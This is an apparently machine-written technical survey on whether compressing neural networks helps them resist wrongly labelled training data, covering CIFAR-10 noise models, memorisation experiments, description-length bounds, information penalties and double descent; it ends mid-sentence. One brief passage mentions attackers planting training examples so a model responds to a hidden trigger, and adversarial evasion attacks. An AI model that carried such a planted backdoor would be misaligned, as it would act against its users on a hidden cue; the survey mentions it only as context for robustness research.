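# Model compression and robustness to corrupted training data

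## Corrupted training data and the kinds of compression

A neural network classifier is a program with many adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples, such as photographs labelled with the objects they show. The aim is for the network to classify new examples correctly too. But training sets contain mistakes, because annotators mislabel pictures, files get damaged, and occasionally someone plants bad examples on purpose. Large networks have enough weights to memorize the whole training set, including these mistakes.

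Model compression usually means shrinking a model so that it takes up less memory and runs faster. Some researchers also value it because a compressed network may be unable to memorize thousands of unrelated errors in its training data, and may have to rely on the patterns that most examples share. Most of the evidence so far on whether this happens, and with what drawbacks, concerns wrong labels in image classification.

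### A training set with one label in five wrong

The running example is the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection that much of the field's work relies on. It has 50,000 small colour photographs, 5,000 from each of ten classes (airplanes, cats, ships and so on). Suppose 20% of the images, chosen at random, each have their label swapped for one of the nine wrong classes, again at random, so that 10,000 labels are wrong. Of the 5,000 cats, about 4,000 are still labelled "cat", about 111 are labelled "ship", another 111 "frog", and so on. A network is trained on the whole set, and its accuracy is measured on new images with correct labels.

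Clean test accuracy is the measure of success. A network that had learned only the ten classes, and learned them perfectly, would score 100% on the clean test but 80% on its training labels. A network that scores 100% on the training labels must have memorised the 10,000 wrong ones, because no rule that holds for other images would produce them.

This kind of noise is symmetric, meaning that every wrong class is equally likely. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes label noise with a table T, where T(i, j) is the probability that an image of true class i is labeled j. For c classes and a noise rate τ, symmetric noise puts 1 − τ on the diagonal and τ/(c − 1) everywhere else, which in the running example means 0.8 and about 0.022. Under asymmetric noise, the wrong label depends on the true class, so a dog is mislabeled as a cat more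 often than as a fish. The extreme form is pair noise, where each class has only one possible wrong label. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) rates pair noise as harder than symmetric noise because the wrong labels are visually plausible.

Label noise can also depend on the individual image. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that ambiguous or degraded images attract more wrong labels than clear ones, so the risk of mislabeling can vary within a class. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) adds open-set noise, where the image belongs to none of the classes and so has no correct label, such as a teapot in CIFAR-10.

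Real labeling errors are image-dependent. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) collected labels from three workers for each CIFAR-10 training image through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of the three sets of labels was wrong for 17% to 18% of the images, close to the rate in the running case. Workers confused trucks with automobiles, and animals with other animals, far more often than they would by chance, and the errors varied with the image even within a class. The running case therefore has a realistic error rate but an unrealistic distribution of errors. Song and colleagues give a range of 8.0% to 38.5% for the reported share of wrong labels in real datasets. The same categories apply to text, for which *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) generates symmetric, asymmetric and input-dependent noise.

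Researchers favour symmetric noise partly because its effects are predictable. Suppose a network classifies a share a of clean images correctly. On new images with the label noise of the running case, it will agree with the given label on a share 0.8a + 0.022(1 − a), or about 72% for a = 0.9. The first term counts correct predictions whose labels the noise left unchanged, and the second counts wrong predictions that happen to match a corrupted label. The share rises with a, so even a noisy test set would, on average, rank networks in the correct order. Systematic errors remove that guarantee, since a network can then match more labels by reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

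*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong across ten widely used datasets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Correcting the labels can change which network scores best. On corrected ImageNet labels, the 18-layer ResNet-18 outperforms the 50-layer ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled test images rises by 6%. This result would be expected if the larger network had learned more of the annotators' habitual mistakes, but the two networks differ in more than their capacity to store errors.

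### Bad training data and bad test inputs

The input in a training example can also be wrong, as when a photograph is blurred, cropped or full of static but correctly labeled. Song and colleagues report that researchers consider wrong labels more harmful than corrupted inputs. An attacker can also plant examples, for instance to make the model respond to a hidden trigger. Such planted examples are an extreme case of errors that follow a pattern.

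All of these act before or during training. Other kinds of damage reach a model only after training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes poisoning, which corrupts the training sample, from evasion, which alters an input to a finished model. The best-known evasion attack is the adversarial example, in which the attacker takes an ordinary image x and searches for the change smaller than some budget δ that most increases the model's error. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) measures a classifier's average performance under milder damage to test images, such as ordinary blur, snow or pixelation, and reserves the term "adversarial robustness" for the worst case.

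Research on compression uses the word "robustness" for all of these. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, tested compressed networks on degraded photographs. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, tested them on photographs from other sources and on adversarial attacks. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied only adversarial attacks. None of the three studies corrupted the training labels. Outside the compression literature, *rSDNet* (2026) treats wrong labels and adversarial perturbations as two forms of one contamination. The distinction matters because a model could resist wrong training labels and still fail on a blurred photograph, or the reverse.

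### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the question pressing with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, keeping the network's size and training settings the same. No rule then linked image to label, so a network could match the labels only by memorising them.

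Networks fitted random labels almost as well as true ones. A small version of Inception, an image network, with 1,649,402 weights and no added constraint reached 100% training accuracy on both. Its accuracy on the test images was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels, where guessing gives 10%. A plain network with one hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34% of the random labels. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with well over a million random labels from 1,000 classes, training accuracy was 95.20%.

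They also tested partial label corruption, with a method slightly different from the running case. With probability p, an image received a label drawn at random from all ten classes. One replacement in ten was therefore correct by chance, so p = 0.2 gives 18% wrong labels. At every value of p the networks fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with p towards 90%, the error rate of pure guessing. A network in the running case can thus memorize all the wrong labels and still retain part of what it learns from the correct ones. The compression experiments have to establish how much it loses and whether a constraint recovers the loss.

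A short proof in the same paper shows that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorise any desired outputs for n inputs of d numbers each. The first d weights define a direction along which all n inputs fall at different points. Each of n hidden units has a threshold just below one input, so the first input along this direction activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. The n output weights can then be set one after another, each correcting the answer for the next input without changing the earlier ones. For the running case, where an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, this comes to 103,072 weights. The small Inception network had sixteen times as many. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments show that ordinary training finds weights that memorise the data.

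Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual explanations of why networks generalise could not be right as they stood. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. It takes its maximum value for networks that fit them perfectly, so the guarantees built on it become empty. Zhang and colleagues also found that explicit regularisation, meaning added restraints such as weight decay and dropout, is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. A network trained with both still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. However, AlexNet, an older image network, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay, so some constraints do hinder memorisation in some networks. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, uses the term "effective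 capacity" for the size of the set of models that a training procedure can reach, which may be much smaller than the set the network's weights allow.

Every network in that comparison on CIFAR-10 had more than a million weights, so the study could not show where memorisation begins to fail. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, varied the width of a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) and the number of training images. The width needed to memorise random labels grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of labels, so doubling the labels required about a third more width. As the training set grew, the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy fell towards about 10 for true labels and about 35 for random ones. Both findings give some support to the compression idea, since memorising takes width and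 time that learning the true classes does not. But the labels were either all true or all random, and a mixture may behave differently.

Attri and Guth also trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed, with growing confidence, on unseen images. A network's predictions on new images after pure memorisation thus depend on its starting weights.

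### What a constraint can limit

The most direct way to reduce a network's capacity is to give it fewer weights. An engineer can make the layers narrower from the start or prune the network, which means removing some of its weights and usually training the rest further. Density is the fraction of weights that remain and sparsity is the fraction removed, so a network at 10% density has 90% sparsity.

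A bottleneck limits the representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, while leaving the number of weights largely unchanged. It can be a very narrow layer or a training penalty that increases with the amount of information about the image that the representation carries. The aim is to keep enough information to tell a cat from a ship but too little to recognise one particular cat.

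For language models, the constraint usually applies to the fine-tuning update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) starts from a trained model, freezes its weights, and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix has a million entries, while a rank-8 update to it consists of a 1,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,000 matrix, or 16,000 numbers. The model stays the same size, but fine-tuning can change it in far fewer ways.

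Dropout and weight decay act during training and leave the network with all its weights. Dropout switches off random units at each step, which makes any single unit an unreliable place to store a particular example. Weight decay penalises large weights, which Zhang and colleagues note amounts to confining the weights to a ball of limited radius.

Shrinking the file of a finished model is a different aim from keeping the model from learning errors in its training data. Quantisation after training stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and engineers consider it successful when the predictions barely change. If the original network has memorised 10,000 wrong labels, a faithful copy will have memorised them too. A constraint has to act during training to keep the network from memorising wrong labels. Pruning falls between the two aims because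 it removes parts of a trained network and then usually trains the rest further.

### Measuring what a model stores

The number of weights is a rough measure of how much a network stores, and information theory provides more precise ones. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to report an uncertain outcome, H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label drawn evenly from ten classes has log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Mutual information, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), is the number of bits of information B provides about A. In the running example, the given label provides about 2.0 of the 3.3 bits in the true class, and none once the labels are completely randomised.

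Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a model, plus the number needed to write down the data given the model. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short description, "repeat 01 half a million times", while a million coin tosses need about a million bits. Random errors, like coin tosses, have no short description, and the argument for compression starts from the number of bits needed to store them.

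Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, warn against inferring good generalisation from a short description. Classical statistical learning theory does contain theorems that favour simplicity, but they concern the whole class of models from which training may choose. If the class is small enough, training error is a good guide to error on new data. More recent accounts of large networks say that training picks a simple model, with small weights or a short description, out of a huge class. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem ties that kind of simplicity to generalisation. The classical theorems also assume that training data and new data come from the same source, and training on corrupted data but testing on clean data breaks that assumption. Under symmetric noise the damage can be repaired, because agreement with the noisy labels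 rises with clean accuracy, but errors that follow a pattern can't be repaired this way.

Researchers explain the effect of constraints in competing ways. On the compression view, a model with limited capacity drops random errors first, because they take more space to store than a rule that many examples share. Others hold that large models handle bad data without being compressed, since their size and ordinary training can let them memorise errors with little harm to their other predictions. A third group objects that constrained models lose rare but correctly labelled cases along with the errors. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives this objection some support, because reducing memorisation lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, although it raised accuracy in an experiment on ImageNet.

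## The argument that random errors cost more to store than rules

The compression view relies on random errors taking more space to store than a shared rule, and counting bits in the running example shows how much more.

### Sending the labels in two parts

Suppose a recipient already has the 50,000 images and needs the labels exactly as given, including the wrong ones. A plain list takes 3.32 bits per image, or about 166,000 bits. A two-part code can be shorter. The first part describes a classifier, and the second lists the exceptions, which are the images whose given labels differ from the classifier's answers, along with those given labels. Under the minimum description length principle, the best classifier is the one that makes the total code shortest.

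Take a classifier that identifies the ten true classes perfectly. Its exceptions are the 10,000 wrong labels, and listing them costs

H(0.2) + 0.2 log₂ 9 ≈ 0.722 + 0.634 ≈ 1.36 bits per image,

or about 68,000 bits in all. The first term pays for marking which labels are wrong, and the second for naming which of nine wrong classes each of them became. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give the same formula for this kind of noise. The cost rises to 2.24 bits per image when 40% of the labels are wrong and to 3.26 bits at 80%.

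The perfect classifier therefore saves about 98,000 bits, and it is worth sending if its description is shorter than that. With ten times as many images and the same error rate, the exceptions would take 680,000 bits, but the classifier's description would be no longer.

A classifier could also reproduce some of the wrong labels, which would shorten the list of exceptions. At a 20% error rate, each exception removed saves about 5 bits, so a refinement of the rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe shortens the total once it removes more than about 200 exceptions. Random errors allow no such saving, because knowing one does not help predict the next. The 10,000 errors could have fallen in about 2^67,800 equally likely ways, and a given classifier matches at most one of them. There are too few classifiers with descriptions shorter than 67,000 bits to match more than a tiny fraction of these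 patterns. Memorising random errors moves bits from the second part of the code to the first, and on average it cannot shorten the total.

This count applies to any labelled dataset, including text, as long as the errors are random once the true class is known. Damaged inputs raise the count only if they make the label hard to predict, as when an image of pure static carries the label "cat". Errors that follow a pattern take fewer bits to store. Pair noise at the same 20% rate takes at most 0.72 bits per image, because each class has only one possible wrong label.

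Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse how well the two-part code chooses a classifier when there are two classes. Their rule picks the classifier h that minimises

λ|h| + log₂ (number of ways to place h's training errors among the m examples),

where |h| is the length of h's description in bits. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary two-part code. If the labels are the best classifier's answers with some flipped at random, the ordinary code finds a classifier as good as the best one as the data grow without limit. This is the situation that the compression argument has in mind, and here the argument has a proof behind it, although the proof gives no rate that holds for every problem.

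The guarantee fails when the errors are not random. If the best classifier is wrong on 20% of examples, the ordinary code can, in the worst case, select one that is wrong on 39%. Zhu and Srebro's construction has an infinite list of mediocre classifiers, each using a different clue in the input. Far enough down the list, one of them fits every training label by chance, and its position on the list takes fewer bits to write than the best classifier's training errors. The remedy is to increase λ, the weight on the model's length. If λ grows with the amount of data, for example as √m (about 220 for 50,000 examples), the error approaches that of the best classifier even in the worst case. If λ shrinks to zero, so that the rule picks the shortest classifier that fits everything, the worst-case error approaches 100%. When the kind of error is unknown, the theory therefore supports giving the model's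 length more weight than the ordinary code does.

### Why a short model generalises

The two-part code concerns the training labels, and a separate theorem connects short descriptions to new data. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, present the classical version, known as Occam's razor. Suppose a learner always outputs a classifier with a description of at most ℓ bits that fits all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new examples is at most ε, provided that

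m ≥ (1/ε)(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

In this proof, a classifier is bad if its error on new examples exceeds ε. A bad classifier labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below e^(−εm). There are about 2^ℓ classifiers with descriptions of ℓ bits, so the chance that any bad one fits all the data is at most about 2^ℓ e^(−εm). With 50,000 clean labels and ε = 10%, a particular bad classifier fits every label with probability at most 2^(−7,213). Therefore, with 99% confidence, any classifier that fits all the labels and has a description of at most about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, has an error of at most 10%.

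In the running example no short classifier fits every label. One that does needs about 68,000 bits, and for that length the formula guarantees only that the error is below 94%, which is worse than guessing. Zhu and Srebro use a version that allows training errors. With high probability, every classifier h satisfies

KL(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (|h| + a small confidence term) / m,

where KL(p ‖ q) is a measure in bits of how far apart two error rates are. Although they state it for two classes, the inequality only counts right and wrong answers, so it carries over to ten. A classifier of 5,000 bits that learns the rule and leaves the wrong labels alone has a training error of 20%. The inequality then limits its disagreement with new, equally noisy labels to about 37%. Under symmetric noise that corresponds to a clean accuracy of at least 78%.

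These guarantees have a condition that neural networks do not obviously meet. Someone must choose the description language before seeing the labels, because a language chosen afterwards could give any classifier a one-bit description. Ordinary training does not search for short descriptions in such a language. Goldberg and colleagues point out that even estimating the length of the shortest program that generates a given string is impossible in general. Sterkenburg and colleagues' warning against inferring good generalisation from a model's apparent simplicity therefore still applies.

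### Information in the weights

Most digits of a trained network's weights may not matter, so file size is a worse measure of what the network has stored about its training set than how much the weights reveal about the particular labels in it. Let x be the training images, y their given labels, and w the trained weights, which vary with the labels and with chance events in training. Then I(w; y | x) is the number of bits that w provides about y to someone who has the images and already knows how labels depend on images in general. Storing that one particular cat is labeled "ship" therefore adds to I(w; y | x), but storing what cats look like does not.

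This quantity appears in the loss function that most classifiers minimise. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the training label. Measured in bits, it is the length of the code for that label when sender and recipient both use the network's predictions, so it plays the part of the list of exceptions. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, split its expected value into separate terms. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, simplified the result for a fixed source of data:

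expected loss = H(y | x) + mismatch − I(w; y | x).

H(y | x) is the uncertainty that remains in the labels given the images. In the running example it is 68,000 bits, if the image determines the true class, and training cannot change it. The mismatch is the extra loss from giving the wrong probabilities, and it is never negative. A network that has learned only the rule does best by giving 80% to the true class and 2.2% to each of the others, for a loss of 1.36 bits per image. Learning the classes better cannot lower the loss further. Only the last term can, and it grows when the weights store individual labels. Training that keeps reducing the loss therefore pushes the network towards memorising, whatever its size.

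Harutyunyan and colleagues also prove that a network that stores little must make errors on its training labels. For n examples and k classes,

expected training errors ≥ [H(y | x) − I(w; y | x) − Σ H(eᵢ)] / log₂(k − 1),

where eᵢ records whether the network gets example i wrong. The reasoning resembles the list of exceptions. To recover a label from the network's prediction, one needs H(eᵢ) bits to learn whether the prediction is right and, if it is wrong, up to log₂(k − 1) more to learn the label. These corrections must supply whatever the weights do not contain.

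Their example uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 80% of the labels changed to a random wrong digit. A network whose weights hold no information about the individual labels must get at least 80% of them wrong. Storing one bit per example lowers the minimum error rate to 40.5%. In the running example, the minimum is 20% at zero bits and about 11% at half a bit per image. The bound is exact for symmetric noise when the weights store nothing, and looser when some wrong labels are more likely than others.

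Baygorrea and Gomes measured a related quantity, how much a network's predictions reveal about the given labels beyond the true class. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST with various shares of wrong labels. On the training images, this information rose as the network memorised, and it stayed close to the minimum that the network's training accuracy implied. On test images with newly drawn wrong labels, it stayed near zero, as it should if the network has stored individual errors and found no pattern in them.

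Storing little information does not by itself make a network a good classifier, since one that answers "cat" to everything stores nothing. The theorem also covers only errors on the given labels, not how much a memorised label harms performance on new images. To estimate that harm, Harutyunyan and colleagues use an earlier bound by Xu and Raginsky, under which the gap between training and test performance is at most √(2σ² I(w; S)/n). Here S is the whole training set, n is the number of examples, I(w; S) is in natural-logarithm units, and σ is ½ when performance means accuracy. If the weights store all the errors in the running example, the bound cannot fall below 69 percentage points, and adding more images with the same share of errors does not improve it. Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, concedes that the bound is too loose to be informative in realistic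 settings. He adds that memorised noise barely affects test error in some special cases but considerably worsens it in typical deep learning.

### Training a classifier without showing it the labels

Adding I(w; y | x) to the loss as a penalty would cancel the term that favours memorising, but nobody can compute it for a real network. Harutyunyan and colleagues control the gradients instead. A gradient gives the direction in which to move each weight, and the weights cannot hold more information about the labels than the gradients provide. In ordinary training, the gradient at the network's outputs is ŷ − y, the predicted class probabilities minus the given label, and the calculation for the lower layers doesn't use the label again.

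Their method, LIMIT, replaces y with the output of a second network that receives only the image. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "ship". The second network has trained on thousands of cats, most of them labelled "cat", so it is likely to predict something close to "cat" for this image too, which pushes the classifier towards "cat". However, the second network also trains on the given labels, so it could memorise the wrong ones and pass the errors on. The proof that no label information reaches the classifier assumes that the second network is independent of the labels, which is not true in practice. LIMIT therefore also penalises large predicted gradients. In tests on MNIST, a stronger penalty reduced memorisation and usually raised test accuracy.

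Ordinary training reached 87.2% clean test accuracy on MNIST with 80% wrong labels, and the best version of LIMIT reached 97.7%. The classifier for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, was a 34-layer ResNet, a standard image network. The table compares ordinary training with DMI, a loss function designed to tolerate noisy labels, and with one version of LIMIT whose second network starts from the best ordinarily trained model.

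| Training labels | Ordinary training | DMI | LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no added errors | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 85.2% | 88.3% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 81.0% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 38.8% | 38.9% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% pair noise | 81.8% | 89.6% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 44.9% | 46.1% | 59.2% |
| Clothing1M, about 40% real errors | 68.9% | 71.2% | 71.4% |

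In the running case (second row), LIMIT comes within 0.3 points of ordinary training on clean labels. The ordinary network already had some protection, because Harutyunyan and colleagues kept the version that scored best on a held-out set with the same kind of noise. The CIFAR-10 figures come from single runs. LIMIT's advantage is much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs whose label errors arose naturally and depend on the image. It scores 2.5 points above ordinary training there and matches DMI.

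The gap between the second network's gradient and the ordinary one also identifies wrong labels. On MNIST with 80% noise, a randomly chosen wrong label had a larger gap than a randomly chosen correct one 99.87% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with 40% pair noise, the hardest case tested, the figure was 91.1%.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared LIMIT with dropout and weight decay on MNIST with 80% wrong labels. They used a network with four hidden layers of 512 units and tuned the strength of each method on held-out data. A network that predicted every true label would have a training accuracy of 20%, because only 20% of the training labels were correct. The network trained with LIMIT stayed at about that level, while the networks with dropout or weight decay soon exceeded it and classified clean images poorly.

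These results support the claim that stored errors lower clean accuracy, at least for random errors in image labels. They are weaker evidence that the gain comes from reducing the information. Adding random noise to the gradients also reduces the label information in them, yet on MNIST with 80% wrong labels it lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 85.3% with one type of noise and to 74.5% with another. Part of LIMIT's gain probably comes from its second network, which can supply a better label than the given one. The results also don't support using smaller networks, because the second network in the CIFAR experiments was another 34-layer ResNet, which doubled the number of weights in training.

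### The price of a random label

Achille and Soatto tested the storage argument more directly, by putting a price on information and observing when a network stopped buying it. They trained with the loss

cross-entropy + β × (information in the weights about the training set).

To control the second term, they multiplied each weight by random noise during training. The more noise a weight can tolerate, the fewer accurate digits it needs and the less information it carries. Memorising one of ten equally likely random labels lowers the cross-entropy by 3.3 bits and raises the stored information by at least as much. The theory therefore predicts that the network will memorise every random label when β is below 1 and none when β is above 1.

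The experiment came close to this. A small version of AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 training sets of various sizes with random labels, switched abruptly from fitting nearly all the labels to fitting almost none as β approached 1. An all-convolutional network and a ResNet did the same on 10,000 random labels, at similar values of β. With true labels, the network learned the classes without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. Because a shared rule lowers the loss on every image, the network still gains by storing it at values of β where it no longer gains by memorizing single labels.

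According to the same theory, the information needed to learn how labels depend on images has a fixed upper limit, however large the training set, while the information needed to memorise random labels grows in proportion to the number of examples. Achille and Soatto found that a network trained on 30,000 images stored more information as the share of corrupted labels rose. Fitting completely random labels took about 4.3 bits more per image than fitting true ones, against a theoretical minimum of 3.3. The measurement is an upper estimate that rests on assumptions about how the weights are distributed, and its zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between measurements are meaningful.

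This experiment is the strongest evidence for the storage argument, because one network changed its behaviour roughly where the theory predicted. It shows that penalising stored information can stop memorisation, but not that removing weights imposes such a penalty.

### Eleven million weights

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 360 million bits, more than 5,000 times the 68,000 needed to store the errors in the running example. Pruning to 1% density leaves about 3.6 million bits, still about fifty times as many as needed. Even if each of the remaining 110,000 weights could store only one usable bit, together they could store every error. They also outnumber the 103,072 weights required for the construction by Zhang and colleagues.

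The network's size is just as much of a problem for the two-part code. In the running example, a perfect classifier saves at most 98,000 bits, but the network at 1% density takes 3.6 million bits to write out. On a literal reading of minimum description length, the list of labels is a better description than any such network, even one that has learned the classes perfectly.

Both difficulties come from assuming that training fills the available storage space. The number of weights times their precision gives the nominal capacity, and Achille and Soatto regard the number of weights as only an upper bound on a network's complexity. When they widened the all-convolutional network on clean CIFAR-10 labels, test error levelled off instead of rising. When they kept the architecture fixed and varied β, test error was high if the weights held too little or too much information, and lower in between.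 The information in the weights, rather than their number, predicted overfitting in these tests.

The compression argument therefore needs the notion of effective capacity that Zhang and colleagues introduced. For wrong labels, this is the number of bits about individual errors that a training procedure writes into the weights. It depends on the architecture, the loss, the optimiser, the length of training and any penalties. Achille and Soatto took a network from memorising all the errors to memorising none by changing only β. Baygorrea and Gomes used no explicit penalty. Their MNIST network had 669,706 weights, or about 21 million bits, and the errors at 20% noise required only about 81,000 bits. Yet in 200 passes through the data with the Adam optimiser, no run with wrong labels reached 99.9% accuracy on its training labels. They had to use stochastic gradient descent with momentum to get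 networks that fitted all their training labels.

Nominal size does eventually limit how much a network can memorise. Attri and Guth found that the width needed to memorise random labels grows as the 0.4 power of their number. Since the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, the weights must increase almost in proportion to the random labels. Some networks are too narrow to memorise their training sets with ordinary training. A network at 1% density may also memorise less than its size allows, perhaps because sparse networks are harder to train or because they need more passes to memorise than they get. Networks tend to learn shared patterns before individual errors, so slower training alone could produce a network that has learned the rule but not the errors.

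A pruned network's better score on clean images does not prove that it lacked the capacity to store the errors. For that explanation to hold, the pruned network must at least have fitted fewer of the wrong labels than the full one. Even then, pruning may only have slowed memorisation, in which case stopping the full network's training earlier might have worked as well.

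## The argument that large models cope with bad data without shrinking

If what a network stores depends more on its training than on its number of weights, shrinking the network may be the wrong remedy for bad labels. Some researchers go further and argue that a model can be too small to handle wrong labels well, while a much larger one can fit every wrong label and still classify most new images correctly.

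### Test error can fall again as a model grows

Textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped function of model size, because models that are too small miss real patterns and models that are too large fit noise in the training set. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example. Test error peaks there and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. The paper called this pattern double descent.

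Belkin and colleagues' clearest case is a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values, so training sets only the output weights. On 10,000 MNIST images, the error peaked at 10,000 hidden features, where the network classified no better than chance. At this threshold, essentially one setting of the weights fits all the data, and it has to put large weights on features that have little to do with the task. Past the threshold, many settings fit, and the training method picks the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). More features allow a smaller norm. When the researchers fitted a curve through ten points, the norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the second curve was visibly smoother. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a polynomial of degree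 1,000 passes through every training point and still follows the true function closely.

Wrong labels raise the peak in test error that can appear as networks grow. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) splits test error into bias, the error of the average prediction over many training sets, and variance, how much predictions change between training sets. As networks grew, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. With clean labels, the rise in variance was usually too small to produce a peak in total error, but label noise made it large enough. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), five-layer convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% wrong labels. The peak was higher at higher noise rates, and it moved to larger networks because noisy labels are harder to fit.

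A network that is well past the threshold on clean labels can therefore be near the peak on noisy ones, and narrowing it can move it onto the peak. Belkin and colleagues found that the threshold for networks with one hidden layer is roughly one weight per training example per class. For the running example, that is 500,000 weights, or about 160 hidden units, so cutting such a network from 2,000 units to 160 would put it near the peak. This estimate is only a rough guide, since they measured the threshold on 4,000 MNIST images and convolutional networks may differ.

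Size is also only one of the factors that determine where a model falls on the double descent curve. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found double descent in modern deep networks both as the networks grew and as training went on. They proposed measuring complexity by the number of examples a training procedure can fit, which depends on the length of training as well as on width. Under heavy label noise, test loss can rise again after the second descent at very large widths, and a peak can also appear as pruning makes a network sparser.

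### Tuning the penalty to the size of the model

The peak is largely a symptom of too little regularisation. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved this for a linear model that sees d random directions of a p-dimensional input and trains with an ℓ2 penalty, also called ridge or weight decay. If the strength of the penalty is the best one for each d, the expected test error never rises as d grows. The part of the signal outside the d directions acts as extra noise, so the effective noise variance is

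σ² + ((p − d)/p) ‖θ‖²,

where σ² is the real noise variance and ‖θ‖² the strength of the signal. A larger model has less of this extra noise, and the tuned penalty prevents the added weights from fitting the rest too eagerly. In a related setting, where the model sees all d inputs, the best penalty is dσ²/‖β‖², with ‖β‖² again the strength of the signal. Twice the noise variance calls for twice the penalty.

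Nakkiran and colleagues then trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-100, without adding any wrong labels. With little or no weight decay, test error showed the double-descent peak as width increased. With the best weight decay for each width, it fell almost steadily. No single value was best for every width, so an experiment that compares a small network with a large one at the same weight decay may use a setting that suits only one of them.

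This result weakens double descent as an argument for large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the peak is no longer expected under ordinary practice such as early stopping, and that it depends on measuring complexity by the number of weights. Someone who tunes weight decay would rarely reach the peak by shrinking a network. Weight decay is itself a compression constraint, so the 2020 theorem supports keeping the model large while limiting its weights, rather than leaving them unlimited.

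A single penalty also works less well when some inputs have noisier labels than others. Nakkiran and colleagues built a case in which 98% of inputs have an exact target and 2% have a target of +20 or −20 at random. There, the best-tuned ridge penalty gave a slightly higher expected error with two training examples than with one (8.179 against 8.157). The noisy inputs need a strong penalty, which worsens the fit to the clean ones. Image-dependent label noise creates the same conflict.

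### How a linear model can hide noise

A large model can sometimes fit noise in its training data without predicting any worse. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* when this happens for a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. When there are more inputs than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The paper studies the set with the smallest norm, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

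The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along different directions, from the most variable to the least. After removing the k largest, Bartlett and colleagues measure how many directions the remaining tail effectively has in two ways:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

If all the variances in the tail are equal, both simply count its directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n, the number of examples. The extra test error caused by fitting the noise is then, up to constant factors,

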